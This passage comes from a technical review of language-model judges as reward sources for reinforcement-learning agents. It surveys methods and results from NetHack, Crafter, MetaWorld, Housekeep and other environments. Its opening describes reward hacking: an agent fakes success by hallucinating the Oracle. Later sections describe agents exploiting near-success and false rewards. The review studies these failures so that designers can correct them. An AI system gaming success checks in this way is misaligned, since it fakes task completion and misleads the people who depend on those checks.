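The flaw was in the task reward, because the environment's own check awarded the 50 points and did not distinguish the Oracle from a monster that looked like one. Llama 2 had compared messages about doors, monsters and gold, and its preference for surviving and fighting was reasonable. Those skills kept the agent alive long enough to find the flaw.

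Potential-based shaping might not have prevented this, because if eating the mold is the easier way to earn the reward of 50, hallucinating may be the best policy under the task reward. The solution is to correct the success check. In a version of the task where success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating, agents trained with Motif still succeeded, though less often.

The judge model's prompt influenced which solution the agent found. With a differently worded prompt that meant almost the same thing, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The two prompts had performed about equally well when the task was to maximise the score, so a designer who compared them only on that task would have missed this difference.

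In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in AI systems, including one about an agent that seeks out hallucinations to fake success in a game. They argue that such behaviour is common and that large pre-trained models can make existing failures worse. Because the anecdotes were chosen for being surprising, they can show that these failures happen in many kinds of system, but not how often.

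### Learning the reward during training

Motif needs a varied set of messages before training starts. Its researchers collected them with an agent trained for a billion steps on the game score, a dense reward. A designer without a dense reward may be unable to collect such data. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement with ONI, a system that labels the agent's own messages during training.

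The language model runs on a separate machine, and the agent keeps playing while it waits for labels. Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of turning the labels into a bonus:

- Retrieval. The model labels each message "helpful" or "unhelpful", and the program stores the label in a table. A helpful message earns 1 and an unhelpful one 0. A message with no label yet also earns 0.
- Classification. A small network learns to predict the same labels, so it can also reward messages that the language model has not seen. The bonus is 1 if the predicted probability of "helpful" is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
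- Ranking. The model compares pairs of messages, and a network learns a score for each, as in Motif.

Classification matched Motif on every task except finding the Oracle, where it still did well, and retrieval did nearly as well. Ranking had no clear advantage over classification, even though only ranking gave graded rewards. Classification used yes-or-no labels, which give the same reward for finding a few gold pieces as for finding hundreds. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the lack of grading mattered little because their agents saw only the start of the game, where the same few messages recur. Still, their result suggests that the graded values of option probabilities may not always improve learning.

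The system needed few labels. Over two billion steps, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of what the agent observed. Training took 19 to 20 hours. Using four graphics processors instead of one produced many more labels but did not significantly change the agent's performance. When the program kept only 1% of the labels, retrieval did much worse, while classification did about as well. A designer can therefore store judgements in a table if there are few distinct descriptions, but has more reason to train a network if there are many varied ones.

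Zheng and colleagues rewarded messages by how closely their words matched a written goal, without accounting for their full meaning. This worked surprisingly well on the main tasks, where it came close to the other methods. But the goals "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold" produced agents that behaved almost identically, because both goals contain the same words. When a language model judged the messages instead, the two goals produced different behaviour.

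Agents could exploit the Oracle task in this study, so its success rates do not show how many agents reached the real Oracle. Zheng and colleagues knew about the exploit but kept the task because it is still hard.

### Four kinds of reward compared

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared four rewards in four environments: MiniWob-Hard (a set of difficult web tasks), the word game Wordle, NetHack, and MetaWorld, in which a simulated robot arm works from camera images. The rewards came from Llama 3 for text and from PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, for images. The agents received only the model's reward, with none from the task itself.

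Preferences distilled into a reward model were the only source of reward that worked in all four environments. Written scores from 0 to 5 did nearly as well on the web tasks but much worse in NetHack. Rewards based on the similarity between a description and a goal did worst overall. On a scale where 100 is best, agents trained on preference-based rewards averaged 89.9, compared with 86.3 for agents trained on rewards designed by people. The 89.9 average includes MetaWorld results obtained after extra training of PaliGemma.

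Rewards written as program code depended heavily on the information the language model was given about the environment. In MetaWorld, code from GPT-4o gave a success rate of 0% when it worked from images alone and 79% when the prompt included an expert's demonstration. When the code could use the robot's joint positions and other measurements, the rate was 5% without background information about how the environment worked and 76% with it. Code from Llama 3 reached only 10% even with that information. Preferences from PaliGemma, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, led to 72% without a demonstration or background information.

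The scores in this comparison were numbers that the model wrote out, so the results don't show how option probabilities would rank. Reading the probabilities instead might have helped, as it did for the open models in the TOPReward experiments. But preferences have another advantage, because the judge only has to pick which of two situations is closer to the goal and doesn't have to use a scale consistently across thousands of separate queries.

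A model that can judge progress may still be poor at choosing actions. When GPT-4o acted as the agent itself, it matched the preference-trained agents only on the web tasks. Language models also struggled to predict what would happen next, with 65% accuracy on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and 0% in NetHack. This suggests that asking a model about a state may be safer than asking it about an action, because judging an action often requires predicting its effects.

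### Rewarding the steps that matter

The same study shows how a language model's reward can make credit assignment easier. In a grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, like the one at the start of this report, the reward model gave high scores when the agent picked up the key and opened the door. The agent needed far fewer steps to learn to reach the goal than when its only reward was a 1 at the end.

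Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues also compared the reward model's scores with the return the agent could expect from each state. The two matched more closely as the agent improved. In Wordle, the correlation was almost perfect when they calculated the expected return for a near-optimal player. The task's own reward correlated less closely with these returns. Potential-based shaping also needs a score that resembles the expected return of a good policy, although here the agents received the score directly.

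They describe a way of using such a score, h, that lets the agent plan over a shorter period:

$$\tilde{r} = r + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,h(s'), \qquad \tilde{\gamma} = \lambda\gamma$$

where s′ is the next state and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 1, the agent learns the original task. Lower values give more weight to the score and less to rewards far in the future. If γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.9, the new discount factor is 0.891, so the agent effectively plans about 9 steps ahead instead of 100. This makes learning easier if the score is accurate, but errors in the score can change which policy looks best.

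### Evidence on stale preferences

The formula also gives a theoretical reason to worry about staleness, because part of the agent's loss depends on how wrong h is in the states the current agent visits. A score fitted to an earlier agent's games may be wrong in those states, even if it is accurate in the ones the earlier agent visited.

An experiment in NetHack supports this. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues removed the part of Motif's bonus that counts repeated messages and instead asked the judge model to prefer sequences without repetition. The agent explored well only when the judge kept comparing new games during training and the reward depended on a sequence of observations instead of a single one. Performance collapsed when all the preferences were collected before training.

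This is more direct evidence of staleness than Lee, Phatale and colleagues had, but it comes from a reward that had to recognise repetition, which changes with the agent's habits. Motif's preferences also came from an earlier agent's games, and they worked well as long as the program counted the repetitions itself. With fresh labels, ONI matched Motif on most tasks but did not surpass it overall. Preferences collected in advance seem to cause fewer problems when they reflect judgements that stay true however the agent behaves, such as whether opening a door is useful.

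### When the model's knowledge does not fit

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues found two cases where the judge model lacked the right knowledge, and each needed a different remedy.

In the first, they changed the meaning of Wordle's colours and called the new game Eldrow. The judge's preferences had matched the value of each state almost perfectly in the normal game, but matched it very poorly in Eldrow. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored the match. So stating a rule can correct preferences carried over from a similar game, at least when the change is easy to describe.

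They also measured perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The rules of Wordle had a perplexity of 5.06 and those of Eldrow 6.97. It would have been hard to predict from this small difference that the preferences would be nearly perfect for Wordle and almost useless for Eldrow.

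The second case was a MetaWorld task called sweep-into, where agents trained on PaliGemma's preferences succeeded only 15% of the time. PaliGemma's perplexity on captions describing the images was 16.03, which suggested that it interpreted the images poorly. After the researchers trained it on about 100 images with captions written by GPT-4o, the agent did much better. These captions described the scenes without rating them, so training PaliGemma to describe the scenes was enough to improve the reward. Its scores on general tests of vision and reasoning fell only slightly.

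A designer who sees poor rewards should therefore check whether the judge model misreads the situation or applies the wrong rule to it. A hint about the rules won't help if the model can't detect whether the object has moved.

### Rewards from a known answer

A different kind of reward uses probabilities without asking for an opinion. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, trained language models to reason before answering questions whose reference answers were already known. After the model writes its reasoning, the program calculates how probable the reference answer has become:

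$$R = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid p, z)$$

where p is the question, z is the reasoning and a* is the reference answer. The model doesn't need to write an answer during training, because the program can score the reference answer directly. The agent also supplies the probabilities, so there is no separate frozen judge.

Suppose the question is 17 × 6, with 102 as the reference answer. Reasoning that works out 10 × 6 and 7 × 6 makes 102 more probable, so it gets a higher reward than reasoning that leads confidently to 112, which makes 102 less probable however convincing it sounds. Because the reference answer defines success, the reward relies much less on the model's prior. BALAR, the medical question-asking method from the first section, does not use a reference answer this way.

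The reward still depends partly on the model's own tendencies, which determine how much a line of reasoning changes the probability. A bad argument that happens to end in 102 can still earn a high reward. A correct response can also earn a lower reward if it uses different words from the reference answer.

The logarithm matters most for long answers. Suppose a reference answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8. The whole answer then has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. If better reasoning raises each token's probability to 0.85, the whole answer's probability is still below 1 in 10 million. A reward equal to the probability barely changes, but its logarithm rises from −22.3 to −16.3.

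Kwiatkowski and colleagues found this difference when they tested Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models on mathematics with short answers that a program could check, and on long answers, such as proofs, that it could not. On the short answers, rewards based on probability or its logarithm performed at least about as well as a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On the long answers, only the log-probability rewards remained useful, performing about as well as ordinary training on the reference answers.

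For long answers, however, the models soon wrote very little reasoning. One possible factor is that the agent supplies its own reward, so training can raise the reward in two ways:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid p, z)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid p) + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid p, z)\right]$$

The first term makes useful reasoning more likely, and the second makes the reference answer itself more likely, as ordinary training does. Adding rewards or penalties to keep the reasoning long lowered performance. The gain on long answers therefore seems to come mostly from learning the answers rather than from better reasoning.

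The same calculation can reward single steps of reasoning. The reward for step k is the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the correct answer, a quantity called pointwise mutual information. A contrastive version subtracts the rise for a wrong answer:

$$r_k = \log\frac{p(a^* \mid z_{\le k})}{p(a^* \mid z_{<k})} - \log\frac{p(a^- \mid z_{\le k})}{p(a^- \mid z_{<k})}$$

where a⁻ is the wrong answer. If a step such as "The answer is" doubles the probability of both answers, each logarithm is 0.69 and the reward is zero. A step that doubles only the correct answer's probability earns 0.69. As in potential-based shaping, the middle terms cancel when the steps are added up, so the agent gains nothing by splitting one useful step into several.

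A robot in a grid world rarely has a reference answer for each step. Its designer may know that the door should open but not whether the robot should go left or right first, so the reward for that choice comes from a judge model's common sense.

### Wording and meaning

Rewards based on the probability of a whole text can also favour particular words. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines a reward that compares a trained model with the version it started from:

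$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here y is a response to prompt x, π_θ is the trained model and π_ref is the original. This is called an implicit reward model because it has no separate output for the score. An explicit reward model adds such an output and can learn from the same preferences. The paper finds that implicit reward models rely more on superficial features of the words, so they often do worse when a response is reworded without changing its meaning.

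When the reward is the log-probability of the agent's response, it is a sum over the response's tokens, so replacing "begin" with "commence" changes the reward directly. A judge model that reads the response and then answers "good" or "bad" assigns a probability to its own answer, not to the agent's wording. Style may still affect that probability, but it doesn't have to. For the same reason, a designer should usually offer fixed options instead of scoring how natural the description of a step sounds.

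### Choosing a source of reward

Option probabilities suit tasks with a manageable number of distinct descriptions and an open judge model whose probabilities the program can read. If the agent needs billions of steps, a small network trained on the judge's answers is more practical, and fresh labels help it stay accurate as the agent's behavior changes. Reward code is a good option when the program has direct access to facts such as a robot's position. Where reliable reference answers exist, using them is safer than relying on a model's opinion.

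The table compares these sources. Exposure to the prior means how easily the model's mistaken expectations can enter the reward.

| Source | Cost | Density | Training needed | Exposure to the prior | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | One short query per new description | Every described step | None for the judge | High | Moderate: the prompt and probabilities are visible |
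| Written score | One query, longer if the model explains itself | Every described step, often in whole numbers | None for the judge | High | Moderate: the explanation may not reflect the real cause |
| Preferences distilled in advance | Many queries first, then very cheap | Every step the network can score | A reward model | High, with added errors from the network | Low |
| Labels collected during training | A steady stream of queries, for a small share of steps | Every labelled or predicted message | None for a table, a small network otherwise | High | High for a table, low for a network |
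| Program code | A few queries, then almost free | Whatever the code specifies | None, but often several revisions | Moderate: wrong assumptions become written rules | High |
| Similarity to a written goal | Low | Every step | None | High, and word order may have little effect | Low |
| Log-probability of a known answer | One pass over the answer | Once per attempt, or at each reasoning step | None beyond the agent's own | Low | High for the answer, lower for the reasoning |

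## When common sense rewards the wrong choice

The same judge model can help an agent in one room and mislead it in another. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) could measure both effects in Housekeep, a simulated home where a robot has to put misplaced objects where they belong. The robot isn't given the correct places, but Housekeep lists them, so the researchers could check each of the model's answers.

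### Where objects belong

Du and colleagues call their method ELLM, short for Exploring with LLMs. For every object and every place the robot has seen, the program prompts text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, with a question about whether the object should go there. If "Yes" has a higher probability than "No", the placement becomes a goal. The robot gets a reward for picking up an object that is not yet in an approved place, and another for putting it in one. It is rewarded for each goal only once per episode.

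The option probabilities therefore determine only which placements earn a reward, so a narrow "Yes" counts as much as a near-certain one. The size of the reward comes from the similarity between the wording of the goal and a description of what the robot did.

The test used four rooms with five misplaced objects each. The table shows how often the model accepted correct places and rejected wrong ones.

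| Room | Misplaced objects | Correct places accepted | Wrong places rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peppermint, lamp, lantern, herring fillets, vase | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| 2 | Lamp, sparkling water, plant, candle holder, mustard bottle | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| 3 | Pack of cola cans, electric heater, helmet, golf ball, fruit snack | 50% | 94.0% |
| 4 | Chocolate, ramekin, pan, shredder, knife | 66.7% | 87.6% |

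The robot trained for 4 million steps on ELLM's reward alone. In three of the four rooms, it had a higher success rate than robots rewarded for novelty. Its success rate was much higher in rooms 1 and 2, where the model accepted most of the correct places, than in rooms 3 and 4. Du and colleagues attribute this difference to the model's errors. That is plausible, but they tested only four rooms, and rooms 3 and 4 may also have been harder for other reasons.

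Some of the errors were sensible answers. The model accepted a vase on the living room table and rejected a pan in the living room cabinet, and both answers are wrong according to Housekeep's list. The list comes from a survey of where people think objects belong, and the respondents probably disagreed with each other. The robot loses as much reward for following a reasonable answer that is missing from the list as for following a foolish one. The survey also makes Housekeep a favourable test for a judge model, because its correct answers are common sense by design.

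Most places are wrong, so a model that rejects 94% of the wrong ones can still reward many mistakes. Suppose a room has 100 possible pairs of object and place, of which 8 are correct. At the rates for room 3, the model would accept 4 correct pairs and between 5 and 6 wrong ones, so more than half of the rewarded placements would be mistakes. At the rates for room 1, it would accept about 7 correct pairs and 6 wrong ones.

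After this training, the robot spent another million steps learning from the correct placements. It then did as well as or better than the robots trained on novelty. In these rooms, the model's errors could delay learning without ruining the final result, because the robot later trained with a correct reward.

### How the agent changes the error rate

ELLM's other test environment was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, suggested goals such as "chop tree" in free text, so this version did not use option probabilities. The table compares the goals Codex suggested with the goals that earned the agent a reward.

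| Kind of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Against common sense, such as attacking a plant | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Wrong for the situation, such as mining stone with no pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% |

The agent could not complete the impossible goals and rarely completed those that did not fit the situation. But it could "attack" a plant by trying the action in front of one, which counted as success. Goals like this made up a sixth of the suggestions but almost a third of the rewarded goals. A designer who checks only the judge model's answers can therefore underestimate how many rewards will be wrong.

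These mistakes did limited harm. The agent unlocked about 6 of the game's achievements per episode, compared with about 9 for an agent with a perfect list of goals and fewer than 3 for agents with novelty rewards. One reason is that the agent could receive the reward for each goal only once per episode. When Du and colleagues removed this limit, the agent repeated a few easy goals and explored little else.

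A missing suggestion could do more lasting damage. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone. The agent received no task reward during this training, so nothing else rewarded it for learning the skill.

### When a wrong judgement changes the choice

Suppose an agent has to choose once between a right and a wrong action. Let Q be the return each action earns from the task reward, b the bonus from the judge model and w the weight of the bonus. The agent's total for each action is Q + wb, so it prefers the wrong action when:

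$$Q_{\text{wrong}} + w\,b_{\text{wrong}} > Q_{\text{right}} + w\,b_{\text{right}}$$

If the wrong action has the larger bonus, this is the same as:

$$w > \frac{Q_{\text{right}} - Q_{\text{wrong}}}{b_{\text{wrong}} - b_{\text{right}}}$$

Suppose the wrong action looks plausible, and the judge model gives "good" a probability of 0.9 and "bad" 0.1. If "good" counts as 1 and "bad" as −1, the bonus is 0.8. The right action looks odd, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, so its bonus is −0.4, which is 1.2 lower. If the right action is truly worth 0.3 more, the threshold weight is 0.3 ÷ 1.2, or 0.25, above which the wrong action looks better to the agent.

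This can happen even when the judge model rates the right action as more likely good than bad. If it gave that action probabilities of 0.6 for good and 0.4 for bad, the bonus would be 0.2 and the threshold 0.5, so a weight of 1 would still mislead the agent. But if the judge model ranks the right action above the wrong one, no positive weight can make the agent prefer the wrong one, however inaccurate the probabilities are.

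The readout also affects the threshold. With log-odds as the readout, the original probabilities give 2.20 for the wrong action and −0.85 for the right one. This widens the gap from 1.2 to about 3.04 and lowers the threshold to about 0.10.

Early in a long task, the true returns of two actions often differ only slightly. For example, the key robot from the first section might have a discount factor of 0.95 and receive a reward of 1 for opening the door. If the right first move leads to an open door on the twentieth step and the wrong one on the twenty-second, the returns are about 0.377 and 0.341. If the first-move bonuses are the same as before and later bonuses are equal on both routes, any weight above about 0.03 makes the slower route look better.

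A judge model can mislead an agent by overrating just one of its many possible actions. Suppose there are 18 wrong places for a vase, and the model accepts each with an independent probability of 6%. It will accept at least one about two times out of three.

This calculation applies to a bonus that the designer adds directly to the task reward. Potential-based shaping does not change the best policy, although a wrong score can still slow the agent down. During ELLM's first phase of training there was no task reward, so the numerator was zero and nothing offset the bonus for an overrated action.

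### Names that suggest the wrong behaviour

A judge model often has little information beyond the names in a description. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how strongly names affect a language model's choices. In this study, the language model was the agent and wrote out its choices. There was no judge model, and the rewards were fixed numbers rather than option probabilities or similarity scores.

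The task was a multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions with unknown average rewards. In one version, the model chose among three fields with average yields of 75, 50 and 25. With helpful names, the best field was called "Productive Grassland" and the worst "Arid Desert". With misleading names, these two names were swapped. In another version, the model recommended clothes. In the results below, rewards did not vary randomly, so trying each action once was enough to find the best one.

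The table shows regret, the share of the possible loss that the model incurred. It is 0 for an agent that always chooses the best action and 1 for one that always chooses the worst. A standard algorithm that ignores names scored 0.15.

| Model | Farm: random strings | Farm: helpful | Farm: misleading | Clothes: random strings | Clothes: helpful | Clothes: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
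| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

A model could go straight to the best action when the names were helpful but stay on the worst when they were misleading. OLMo had a regret of 1.00 in the clothing task when the actions were misleadingly named "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". Gemini resisted misleading names in the farm task but not in the clothing task, which also required it to use information about the customer and the climate.

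Each condition had only ten runs, and Austin and colleagues acknowledge that firm statistical claims need more. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the largest probably are not, because an average of 0.97 is possible only if almost every run went badly.

A warning in the prompt that names might be misleading increased exploration slightly. Adding an instruction to explore had a larger effect. Both usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful, but the size of the effect varied widely across models and tasks.

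These results are relevant to how a judge model reads a description, not to how a reinforcement-learning agent learns. A frozen judge model may be even harder to correct than the models in this test, because it never receives the rewards that contradict the names. The agent does receive the task reward, and it may not read the names at all. If a description calls a field "Productive Grassland", the judge model may favour entering it, but the agent can still learn from a poor harvest to stay away.

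### Actions that work differently from what the model expects

Even when names are accurate, a model may be wrong about what an action does. In *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics*, Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini choose a robot's actions in a version of VirtualHome, the simulated home that Lee, Shin and colleagues used. The model was again the agent, and it wrote down its choice from a list of actions each time. The study involved no training, option probabilities or similarity scores.

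When the task was to throw away an apple, the model usually had the robot pick up the apple, open the bin and choose "drop". In this simulator, dropping an object only removes it from the robot's hand. The apple counts as thrown away only if the robot uses the separate "put in" action. The robot succeeded in 2% of its attempts.

Washing a plate failed because the tap is separate from the sink, and the robot has to turn it on first. Brushing teeth failed because the model often had the robot pick up the toothbrush before opening the toothpaste, which takes a free hand. The table shows how much a hint or a change to the simulator helped. Each figure comes from 50 attempts in which the model also had a plan it had written earlier in the simulator's action language.

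| Task | Original | With a hint | With a change to the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw away the apple | 2% | 88% ("put the apple in the bin") | 100% (no "drop" action) |
| Wash the plate | 2% | 84% ("turn on the faucet") | not tested |
| Brush teeth | 10% | 34% ("need a hand free") | 90% (toothpaste already open) |

A short hint largely solved the problems with the apple and the plate, where the model lacked one fact. It helped less with the toothpaste, because the model also had to work out an order of actions that kept one hand free.

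Borro and colleagues then changed the home's starting state to create an "adversarial" environment, in which the television was already on and the bin, fridge and microwave were open. They compared two methods. In one, the robot followed a plan exactly. In the other, the model used the plan as a guide but chose each action from those currently possible.

| Information used to write the plan | Plan alone: normal home | Plan alone: changed home | Plan as guide: normal home | Plan as guide: changed home |
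|---|---|---|---|---|
| No details of the home | 48% | 0% | 69% | 66% |
| Full details, including what is open or on | 36% | 13% | 75% | 77% |

These figures are averages over four tasks. Choosing each action from an up-to-date list made the robot much less dependent on the model's earlier predictions. But some of the changes, such as an open bin or fridge, also made the tasks easier by saving a step for an agent that noticed them. When the plan included no details of the home, success at throwing away the apple rose from 2% to 10% under the step-by-step method, while success at watching television fell from 98% to 64%.

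A judge model with the same assumptions could reward the wrong action. Given the sentence "The robot dropped the apple at the open bin", it might well answer "good", and the agent would earn a bonus for leaving the apple on the floor. The sentence "The apple is on the floor beside the bin" would leave the model much less to assume. The study suggests such errors are likely, but it did not measure what an agent would learn from them.

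### Rewards for getting close

A correct judgement can also mislead an agent if the agent gets as much reward for being near success as for succeeding. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in MiniHack, a set of dungeon games based on NetHack. In one of them, the agent has to fetch a key and open a chest in a maze of rooms. GPT-4 chose the more interesting image from each of many pairs, and a small network learned from these choices to score images. The reward therefore came from a model trained on preferences, as in Motif, and not from an option probability or a similarity score.

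An agent trained only on this reward often carried the key to the chest and then stayed beside it. The network gave a high score to standing at the chest with the key, which is reasonable because something interesting is about to happen. But opening the chest ended the episode, so the agent stopped receiving rewards. In a second game, the agent often picked up the key but did not explore enough to find the door and reach the exit.

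Sancaktar and colleagues solved much of this problem by adding a reward for uncertainty. Several networks predict what will happen next, and the agent earns more where their predictions disagree:

$$r = r_{\text{sem}} + \beta\, r_{\text{dis}}$$

Here r_sem is the score for how interesting the state is, r_dis is the disagreement and β is a weight. The program uses a larger β once the agent has reached an unusually interesting state. The agent therefore goes to the chest first, then has a reason to try something new there. As the networks learn what happens beside the chest, their disagreement should shrink, which reduces the reward for hovering there.

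Averaged over ten training runs, the agent completed the two games more often with both rewards than with either alone. It also made fuller use of GPT-4's judgement, because the combination rewarded it for going beyond the states that GPT-4 picked out as interesting.

This finding probably applies to option probabilities too, since the robot in the safe square had the same reason to wait. But the agent had no task reward during this test, and a large enough reward for opening the chest would have given it a reason to end the episode.

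### Skipped and reordered steps

Near-success is especially hard to recognise from a single image. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm with a reward from CLIP, a model that measured how closely the camera image matched the written task.

When the task was to close a window, the gripper moved near the window but never touched the handle. When the task was to open a door, it moved to where it would be after opening the door, also without touching the handle, and got stuck there. It never completed the task during training. Even in a recording of an expert pressing a button, the similarity score did not rise steadily as the arm got closer to finishing.

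Fu and colleagues call such rewards fuzzy because they capture roughly what the task involves but miss details that determine whether it succeeds. To correct this, they train two small networks to adjust CLIP's output so that successful attempts score higher than failed ones. Training these networks requires examples of success, so a second agent, trained without CLIP's reward, takes turns controlling the arm until there are enough.

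In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether similarity scores reflect the order and completeness of steps. They trained vision-language models on recordings of expert play paired with matching instructions. They then altered the pairs so that the play no longer fulfilled the instruction, by reversing recordings, adding "do not" to instructions, swapping the order of two steps or cutting off one of them. The models still gave many of these pairs high scores.

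In a task such as turning off a machine and then repairing it, this reward might be just as high when the agent does the two steps in the wrong order. If the agent has to pick up a tool and then repair the machine, it might be rewarded for picking up the tool and have less reason to continue. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards even for falling off cliffs.

The judge models in this study based their rewards on similarity, which reduces a whole recording and a whole instruction to one comparison. A judge model that answers a question can take the order of events into account if the prompt describes it. If the prompt contains only "The robot repaired the machine", the model has no information about whether the power was off, and option probabilities would have the same weakness.

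### False rewards and missing rewards

Huang and colleagues also measured how such rewards affect learning. They compared two similarity rewards with a novelty bonus, which rewards unfamiliar observations, and with the task reward alone. One similarity reward used only the current image, and the other used recent changes. The table gives the score in each environment, where higher is better. "Filtered" refers to a correction explained below.

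| Reward added to the task reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Current image | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Recent changes | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Current image, filtered | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Recent changes, filtered | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Current image, filtered, with novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
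| Recent changes, filtered, with novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Without the filter, agents trained with either similarity reward scored lower in all three environments than agents given no extra reward, although in Montezuma's Revenge the difference for recent changes was tiny.

To find out which kind of error mattered more, Huang and colleagues started with a perfect reward and damaged it. In one version, they removed the rewards for some correct subgoals. In the other, they kept all the correct rewards but added a single false reward of 0.1 at various locations. The false rewards reduced the final score more than the missing rewards did.

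The researchers compared the two kinds of damage by removing a certain percentage of the correct rewards and adding false ones to the same percentage of the map. A map has far more locations than subgoals, so there can be many more false rewards than missing ones. The experiment therefore shows that small false rewards can hurt the agent's performance when they are widespread, but not that one false reward is worse than one missing reward.

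In theory, wrongly counting a subgoal as complete also misleads the agent more than missing a completed one. Suppose a score estimates the best return the agent can still earn, the only reward is 1 at the goal, and the discount factor is 0.95. A state 20 steps from the goal is worth about 0.36. If a judge model wrongly counts a subgoal as complete, the score may treat the goal as 10 steps away and give the state 0.60. The agent then has a reason to go to that state, but will have to go back to complete the subgoal. If the judge model instead missed a subgoal the agent had completed, the score would be too low, but it would not attract the agent to the wrong place.

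Huang and colleagues show that false rewards can raise the upper limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy, while missing rewards leave this limit unchanged. This limit describes the worst case, so it doesn't show which error is more harmful in a typical task.

Their filter, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), pays only when the similarity passes a strict threshold, and it pays less for instructions that seem to be fulfilled all the time:

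$$r = \max\left(\mathbf{1}[p \ge \hat{q}] - f,\ 0\right)$$

The first term is 1 if the similarity score p reaches the threshold q̂ and 0 otherwise. The second term, f, is the share of recent steps on which the same instruction reached the threshold. If the model detects "climb the ladder" on 40% of recent steps, the reward for each detection is only 0.6.

The filter roughly tripled the Minigrid score for the reward that used the current image, which suggests that false rewards were part of the problem. But the benefit over simpler methods is less clear. Minigrid scores with the filter and the novelty bonus together were only slightly higher than with the novelty bonus alone. In Crafter, every version with a similarity reward did worse than the task reward alone. The combination clearly beat every simpler alternative only in Montezuma's Revenge.

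Results from ELLM also suggest that false rewards are not always so harmful. In one test, Du and colleagues used a trained captioning model to describe what the agent had done in Crafter. Because of captioning errors, the agent was often rewarded for the wrong achievement, such as chopping grass when it had chopped a tree. Performance fell but remained fairly good. Chopping a tree is useful anyway, so a false reward for it still encourages a useful action, unlike a false reward for falling off a cliff.

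Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had extremely sparse rewards and required many steps, which may exaggerate the harm from false rewards. They also note that rewarding partly correct behaviour can help an agent explore. Their finding is a good reason to be cautious with a judge model that often answers "good" by mistake, but it doesn't establish how harmful the two errors are relative to each other in general.

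### When common sense corrects the agent's goal

A judge model's prior can also add something that the task reward leaves out, as GPT-3's did by penalising the island robot for getting wet. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) studied a less visible gap called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent earns its reward in training but has learned a different goal. The difference shows only when the environment changes.

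The agent, a mouse in a maze, earned a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. The reward was correct, but it was the same for a mouse that looked for the cheese and one that just went to the corner. When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere after training, a mouse that had learned to go to the corner could miss it.

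The correction had four steps:

1. After two-thirds of the training, the researchers showed GPT-4 Turbo a sample of the agent's routes and asked how the training might fail. In 80% of the queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.
2. They ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, without training it there, and recorded 158 routes.
3. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these routes, written as text. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers, because GPT-4 chose the second route 56% of the time and the first 43%.
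4. They trained a reward model on the preferences and used it in place of the task reward for the rest of the training, which took place in the original mazes.

The researchers repeated this while varying the size of the area where the cheese could appear during training. The new reward improved results in unfamiliar mazes for seven sizes and matched the original reward for three. The agents also kept their full score in the training mazes. GPT-4 could not solve the mazes well itself, so a model can sometimes correct an agent at a task the model performs badly.

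The improvement was greatest when the cheese's position varied moderately within the corner area. There was no improvement at a size of 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. Every successful route in training at that size ended at both the cheese and the corner, so even with a reward that favoured cheese, the agent never experienced reaching one without the other. When the area was large, the agent learned to look for cheese without help, which left less to correct.

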